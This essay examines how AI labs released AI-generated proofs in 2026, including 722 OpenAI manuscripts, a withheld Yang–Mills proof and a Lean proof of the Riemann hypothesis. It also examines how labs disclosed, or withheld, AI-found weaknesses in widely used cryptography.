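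The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. If a lab has significant results anyway, it should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. When nobody understands the proof yet, the group wants the lab to:

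- search for earlier work that contains the same ideas, and cite it
- use its models to produce a readable paper
- deposit the paper in a repository that no AI lab controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes
- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- provide a Lean proof or similar where possible, and say what remains unchecked
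- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve

Labs should also pay for the work of understanding what they release, though existing non-profit bodies should decide how to spend the money.

The medallists and the advisory group were both concerned that a correct result can be public while almost everything else that makes it useful is not. Anyone may be able to confirm that a theorem is true even though no one can explain why. The lab may also be the only one with the knowledge and the model needed to get similar results. According to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, the advisory group warned of a two-tier system in which labs outpace everyone else. The mathematician Capucci (2026) summarised another of the group's points, that labs would help more by giving all mathematicians fair access to frontier models.

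### 722 manuscripts in one day

A week after the advice, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. thezvi cites an estimate that they solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One manuscript proves that two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with a previous record of about n^2.37. The method has no practical use yet because nobody has found a case where it runs faster than existing ones.

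OpenAI had asked its model to attempt about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt. Solutions took about three hours of computing on average, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof. If each family counts as one problem, the model solved roughly 9% of those it tried. Without the figure of 4,000, readers could easily conclude that the model solves almost anything.

OpenAI followed the advisory group's recommendations in part. It reported the number of attempts and the typical effort, and set rules for revising and citing the manuscripts. At least part of the prompt also became public, since thezvi quotes an instruction to solve each problem even if it was "open". But OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own repository rather than an independent one, and it did not name the model, though thezvi infers that it was the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

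Some of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three that did not, leaving 719. The small number of withdrawals mainly reflects the errors people found quickly. An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read all 722.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, condemned the release the next day. AHM (2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and said OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's central request. OpenAI did keep using a private model, but that model had already solved more than 100 major problems before the group gave its advice, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026). The group had asked for prompt release in such cases, and keeping the solutions secret would have left people working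 for years on problems that were already solved.

### Yang–Mills: a proof in the hands of five physicists

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, one part of another Millennium Prize Problem, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists led by David Gross.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. They often calculate with it by replacing space and time with a grid of points. To show that the theory "exists", mathematicians need to prove that something well defined remains when the grid becomes infinitely fine and the region it covers becomes infinitely large. OpenAI did not solve the other part of the prize problem, which is to prove the "mass gap", meaning that the theory has no massless particles.

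OpenAI's model produced the written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. It later explained that it had not expected or asked for such an important claim, and thought it had a duty to check the claim before passing it on. It compared this check to the screening that preprint servers do.

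The physicist Peter Woit of Columbia University attacked this arrangement from the start in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) and noted that the advisory group had called for the details to be released immediately. A commenter on a later post by Woit made a better comparison than the committee's, likening the arrangement to a preprint server that publishes the titles and summaries of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers. Because OpenAI had already publicised the result, the committee's caution kept other experts from testing the claim without protecting anyone if it was mistaken. Scientists similarly had to wait six months for AlphaFold 3's code.

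On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. It published about a million lines of Lean but still withheld the written proof, which its members said they did not claim to understand fully (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Within hours, other groups were using AI to turn the Lean code into their own explanations (Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, 2026), so withholding the written proof was achieving little.

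The committee released all 1,147 pages in late November, citing the controversy over its decision. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), the committee also published assessments of two other claims by OpenAI, which he calls highly incomplete. One claim was that OpenAI had a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit objects that the construction lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Physicists could have raised this objection a month earlier if they had seen the proof.

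Woit also argues that the main result falls short of the first half of the prize problem. The official description excludes proofs that show only that some limit exists, without establishing its properties. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on stays between fixed bounds, so some selection of its terms must settle on a single value, but boundedness alone doesn't determine whether that value is 0 or 1. A proof that some limit exists might likewise leave open whether that limit is the theory physicists want.

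The committee judged that the proof met the first requirement. One member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Witten, who calls the result a "very important milestone". Their opinion matters, but the dispute is about whether OpenAI proved the right statement, and Lean can't determine that. Many experts should have been able to examine it from the first day.

Whatever the five physicists on the committee intended, they also had a month in which nobody else could compete with them to explain the written proof. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that members of its expert groups would get credit for the explanations they wrote (Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*).

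### The Riemann hypothesis: certified in a day

Anthropic's release was simpler. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, and the places where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of exactly ½. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker result, that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros.

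After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could work quickly partly because the hypothesis is short and precise. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is much harder to state in code, so experts had more to argue about.

No one can learn much by reading the proof's 17 million lines, which would take 197 days without a break at one line a second. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November and would take about 21 hours at the same speed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions. But readers cannot learn from even the shorter one which ideas matter or how Claude came up with them. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line",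 but a remark like that is not enough for someone else to use the same method.

| | Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts | Yang–Mills | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders got | paper and Lean proof, soon after a press call | 722 manuscripts, some with Lean proofs | press release, then Lean code after two weeks and the written proof after a month | Lean code at once |
| What they could check | the theorem, though the paper and Lean proof differ | theorems with Lean proofs, while experts had to read the rest | nothing at first, then whether the code proved the right statement | the theorem, within a day |
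| What they learned about the method | number of agents, time and tokens | number of problems tried, typical computing, part of the prompt | dates on which the model produced the proofs | Alpöge's account of guiding Claude |

### Release at once or prepare first?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists ask for too much understanding. He writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to understand. He therefore considers a verified machine proof one more tool. On this view, a lab should publish promptly so that everyone can build on the result.

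OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports him. The hypothesis implied that a certain logic problem would take exponentially long to solve in the worst cases, and hundreds of papers relied on it. OpenAI released the model's output on 26 October, the day it announced the Yang–Mills result. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Because they could read the argument, they could improve and explain it rather than just use the theorem as a tool.

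Nguyen's reply does less to answer the medallists' worry about students and future ideas. A researcher can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but a student learns little that way. M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich, the other author in *Two responses*, places some of the blame on mathematicians. He argues that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so it is odd to complain when machines become very good at producing them. He is right about the incentives, but fixing them would not make OpenAI's manuscripts easier to read.

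The argument for preparing a proof before release is that a badly presented one can mislead people, as with the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes papers and the three withdrawn manuscripts. But Hansen's team found the mismatch because OpenAI had published both versions. Preparation can prevent confusion only if the lab also keeps quiet about the result in the meantime. OpenAI instead announced the Yang–Mills result before letting the committee check it. When a lab does keep quiet, other researchers may spend that time on a problem that is already solved.

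A lab can release an AI's output and also ask experts to explain it. OpenAI did both for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the experts it asked included the people who had proposed the hypothesis. The same approach would have worked for Yang–Mills. There was no safety reason to withhold that proof, because criminals have no use for a proof about quantum fields. There may be such a reason to withhold weaknesses in cryptography.

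Releasing AI-found proofs promptly does less to share the method than the proofs themselves. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Woit suggests treating these proofs like experiments, so that anyone who publishes one would have to describe which agents, prompts and training data produced it. A commenter objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand the new tools, not to repeat each discovery. His answer is convincing because an AI procedure, unlike a person's sudden idea, can be run on thousands of other problems. That also makes the procedure commercially valuable, so labs are more likely to keep it secret than the proofs.

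Fair access is the hardest request to meet. OpenAI was still training its model when the agents solved Navier–Stokes, and a lab may have good reasons not to give the public an unfinished system. Some of the October problems may not have required that model, since one user told thezvi's readers that his agents had already solved a few with public models. For the rest, the lab with the strongest private model can build on each published result before anyone else. OpenAI could share some of that advantage without a general release by letting outside mathematicians choose some problems and use the model under supervision.

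## Cryptography in 2026: weaknesses found by AI and methods withheld

Cryptography is the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates, so a discovery in it can be dangerous to publish, unlike the Yang–Mills proof. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

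Earlier in the year, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each announced weaknesses in other systems and named the systems. Few people depended on them, and better alternatives were available.

### Private report, repair, publication

In coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details only after users have received a fix. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* describes an example from October 2026, in which an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, which many computers on the Bitcoin network run. The developers released patches before the public heard about the bug.

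Researchers often set a deadline as well, after which they publish the flaw, because a company with unlimited time might never fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it.

All of this assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. A bug in Bitcoin Core is a mistake in one program, so its developers can correct it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they found in 2026 are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Every program that uses an affected algorithm has the weakness, even if its programmers made no mistakes, and the only fix is to switch to a different algorithm.

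### Why cryptography takes years to replace

RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on it being easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. A large enough quantum computer could recover them, though nobody has built one. The US standards body, NIST, has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics, and governments were already asking organisations to adopt them before the labs' discoveries.

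The change is slow because two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that many applications and devices also come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the job to preparing computers for the year 2000. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, he asked people to imagine having to touch "every piece of software that communicates over the internet".

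The problem is worse for hardware. A device may use a digital signature, a mathematical proof of who sent something, to check that an update comes from its manufacturer. Someone who could forge the signature could install anything on the device. But the part that checks signatures can be difficult or impossible to change once the device is in use, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, so the owner may have to buy a new device.

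A new algorithm also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The US National Security Agency, or NSA, warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the change of algorithm will take, and z is the time until an attack becomes practical. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems. A record that it sends just before it finishes must stay secret for another 20 years, so the hospital is safe only if no attack becomes practical for 25 years. For a company that needs five years, a 90-day warning makes very little difference.

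### Findings in HAWK, RSA and unnamed systems

HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours, working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. At 128 bits of strength, that would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

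No product used HAWK, so the attack put nobody's data at risk, and publishing it stopped a weak design from becoming a standard. The attack was also easy to check. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code could run it and see whether it recovered the secret key.

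Anthropic's other result that day, a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, was much harder to check. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because even the faster version takes far too long. Claude developed the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right. The full version of AES is used almost everywhere.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. Its AI agents had found them within weeks, with guidance from human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, one gets round older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk. Some old systems still use keys this short, although US standards have ruled them out for new signatures since 2014. The announcement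 gave the owners of these systems another reason to switch to longer keys.

The December findings affect systems that people still rely on. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The table also includes papers that Anthropic published on 30 November on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Many people confused these papers with the secret discoveries.

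| | HAWK | 1024-bit RSA | Lattice papers | December findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learned of it, and when | public on 28 July | public in early November | outside cryptographers from 16 November, US government before release, public on 30 November | US government first, on an undisclosed date, then Britain and some companies, public from 2 December |
| In use? | no | only in old systems | yes, but the attack is impractical | yes |
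| Replacement | other post-quantum signatures | longer keys, available for years | not needed yet | post-quantum standards, only partly adopted |
| What outsiders could check | the attack itself, by running it | any broken key, by multiplying the two primes | full papers and proofs | nothing about the methods |

### Two weeks of rumour

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum method that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. As an invented example, suppose an old method needs 2^n steps to break a key of size n, and a new one needs 2^300 × n. The old method is faster for a key of size 100 (2^100 steps versus about 2^307), but the new one is faster for a key of size 1,000 (about 2^310 steps versus 2^1000).

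The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewed the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack but recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

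The public had no such assessment while the drafts were circulating. On 25 November, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the labs were withholding cryptographic bombshells. Four days later an Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's new website, and people took the existence of a group for handling broken cryptography as a sign that some cryptography had been broken. Knodel (2026) notes the irony in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*.

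The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that can't be directly turned back into the text. But Hoskinson had not added any random data to the title before hashing it, so people could hash guesses until one matched, and they had found the title by the next morning.

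The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. He had a point, because although the two-week delay gave the panel time to prepare its assessment, nobody had anything to repair. Anthropic could have told the public from the start that the papers endangered no system in use, and still withheld the details for those two weeks.

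Some critics went further and wrongly concluded that the whole scare was unfounded, when the labs had also found the weaknesses they disclosed in December. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", without naming the companies or the cryptography. Outsiders could not be sure whether the announcement referred to the lattice papers until the next day, when Whitehouse said the discovery concerned other algorithms.

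Investors also had to guess. Bloomingbit reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* that the price of Bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures, fell sharply. Many rumours were circulating at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the labs' silence.

### The case for keeping the methods secret

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Their test favours secrecy more clearly here than it did for GPT-2. Unlike the maker of a faulty browser, a bank can protect itself without seeing the labs' methods, because it should adopt the post-quantum standards whatever the weakness is. An attacker needs the method, and would have years to use it against organisations that had not finished adopting those standards.

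Knowing the algorithm's name would still help defenders. A hospital that can't replace everything at once could use it to decide what to replace first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded, but an outsider can't judge how good a stopgap it is. The labs presumably withheld the name because it would also show attackers where to look.

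People have had to work from conflicting clues. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told one questioner to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system, was affected (quoted by Gongora in *Digital security*). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version that online finance uses. Both may be right, since Prince may only have been recommending caution. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from one particular elliptic curve. Organisations can't protect themselves without revealing something about what worries them, though that curve was already due for replacement because of quantum computers.

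Withholding a method is also different from not looking for one. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts delays in disclosure when people need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research because potential adversaries would continue theirs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). Green had made a related point in July. He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since the world is changing its cryptography anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026).

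The NSA seems to have wanted more control over that research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (6 December 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend it. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the Financial Times described a narrower request, that the companies limit the research to small teams working closely with the agency. The companies appear to have continued, and they cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement.

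They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder academics who test such systems. In November, Chris Peikert, a member of the review panel, had asked labs to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to use them. He also wanted labs to publish their failed attacks. A month of failed attacks by a model is a reason to trust a system a little more, and publishing them would help criminals very little. The full panel later asked labs to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

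### Who got the warning

A browser maker wants all its users to be safe, whereas the NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so a weakness that threatens American banks may also be useful to it against foreign targets. The labs had good reasons to go to the US government, which can bring together thousands of suppliers and has experience keeping secrets. But other countries still have reason to worry when an American intelligence agency learns of weaknesses first and helps decide what everyone else may know.

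Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December. Countries outside such partnerships may have heard only the public warning. Companies also had unequal access to information. "Yes, we were briefed on something," Prince wrote, adding that he could not give all the details yet (AP's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). A competitor without a briefing had to decide how much to spend based on posts like his. On 30 November, two Democrats in Congress requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials.

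Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to move their most critical systems even sooner. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Britain has similar targets and has not brought them forward. Whitehouse called the timetable "sufficient in order to manage the risk effectively", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, though he also said the deadlines were not optional.

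An outsider could easily conclude that the companies know something that makes 2031 too late. A more ordinary explanation is that a young software company has few old machines to replace, while a railway may have thousands. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and much of the remaining work is inside large organisations. Only people who have seen the findings can tell which explanation is right.

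### Taking the labs' word

Without the methods, the public has to trust two companies that both benefit from looking powerful. Britain's confirmation helps. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Whitehouse as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse has no AI model to sell, and he also reassured people that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. However, his agency had learned of it from the Americans, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it. His statement is good evidence that the discovery is real, but outsiders can learn little from it about how serious the threat is.

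Cryptographers have ways to prove that an attack works without publishing the method. Outsiders could create a fresh key and challenge a lab to break it. If the lab succeeded, everyone would know that the attack worked, but not how. The lab would have to name the algorithm, though, and the test is no use if the attack still takes too much computation to carry out. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent, let someone show that a statement is true without revealing why, but they too would normally require the lab to say what it was claiming to break.

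A lab that does not want to name anything could still post a hash of its full findings, combined with enough random data to stop anyone from guessing the contents. When the lab eventually published the findings, anyone could confirm that it had them in December 2026 and had not changed them since. The hash would not help anyone plan for 2027, but it would make an exaggerated claim easier to expose later.

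### How long the secret could last

Two labs separately found weaknesses, apparently within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If it was the same one, a third group with a similar model might well find it. If the weaknesses were different, there are probably more, and keeping these two secret would not prevent someone from finding another.

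Suppose, for illustration, that five other groups could find a particular weakness and that each independently has a 20% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none has found it after t years is 0.8^(5t). That is 57% after six months, about when the two labs expect to have moved their own systems, and about 1% after four years, close to the first big government deadline. The groups' real chances of finding the weakness are unknown, and the announcement may have raised them by alerting every capable group that there is something to find. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the risk that someone could steal the method from the labs.

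Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that states are the main concern. States are also the attackers most likely to find a weakness independently, and they would have good reason to keep it secret, so the labs can't wait for signs of an attack before deciding that others know what they withheld.

Project Zero's 90-day deadline would be far too short for a change that takes years, but Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for publishing their methods. They also named no condition for publication, such as a certain share of critical systems having changed over.
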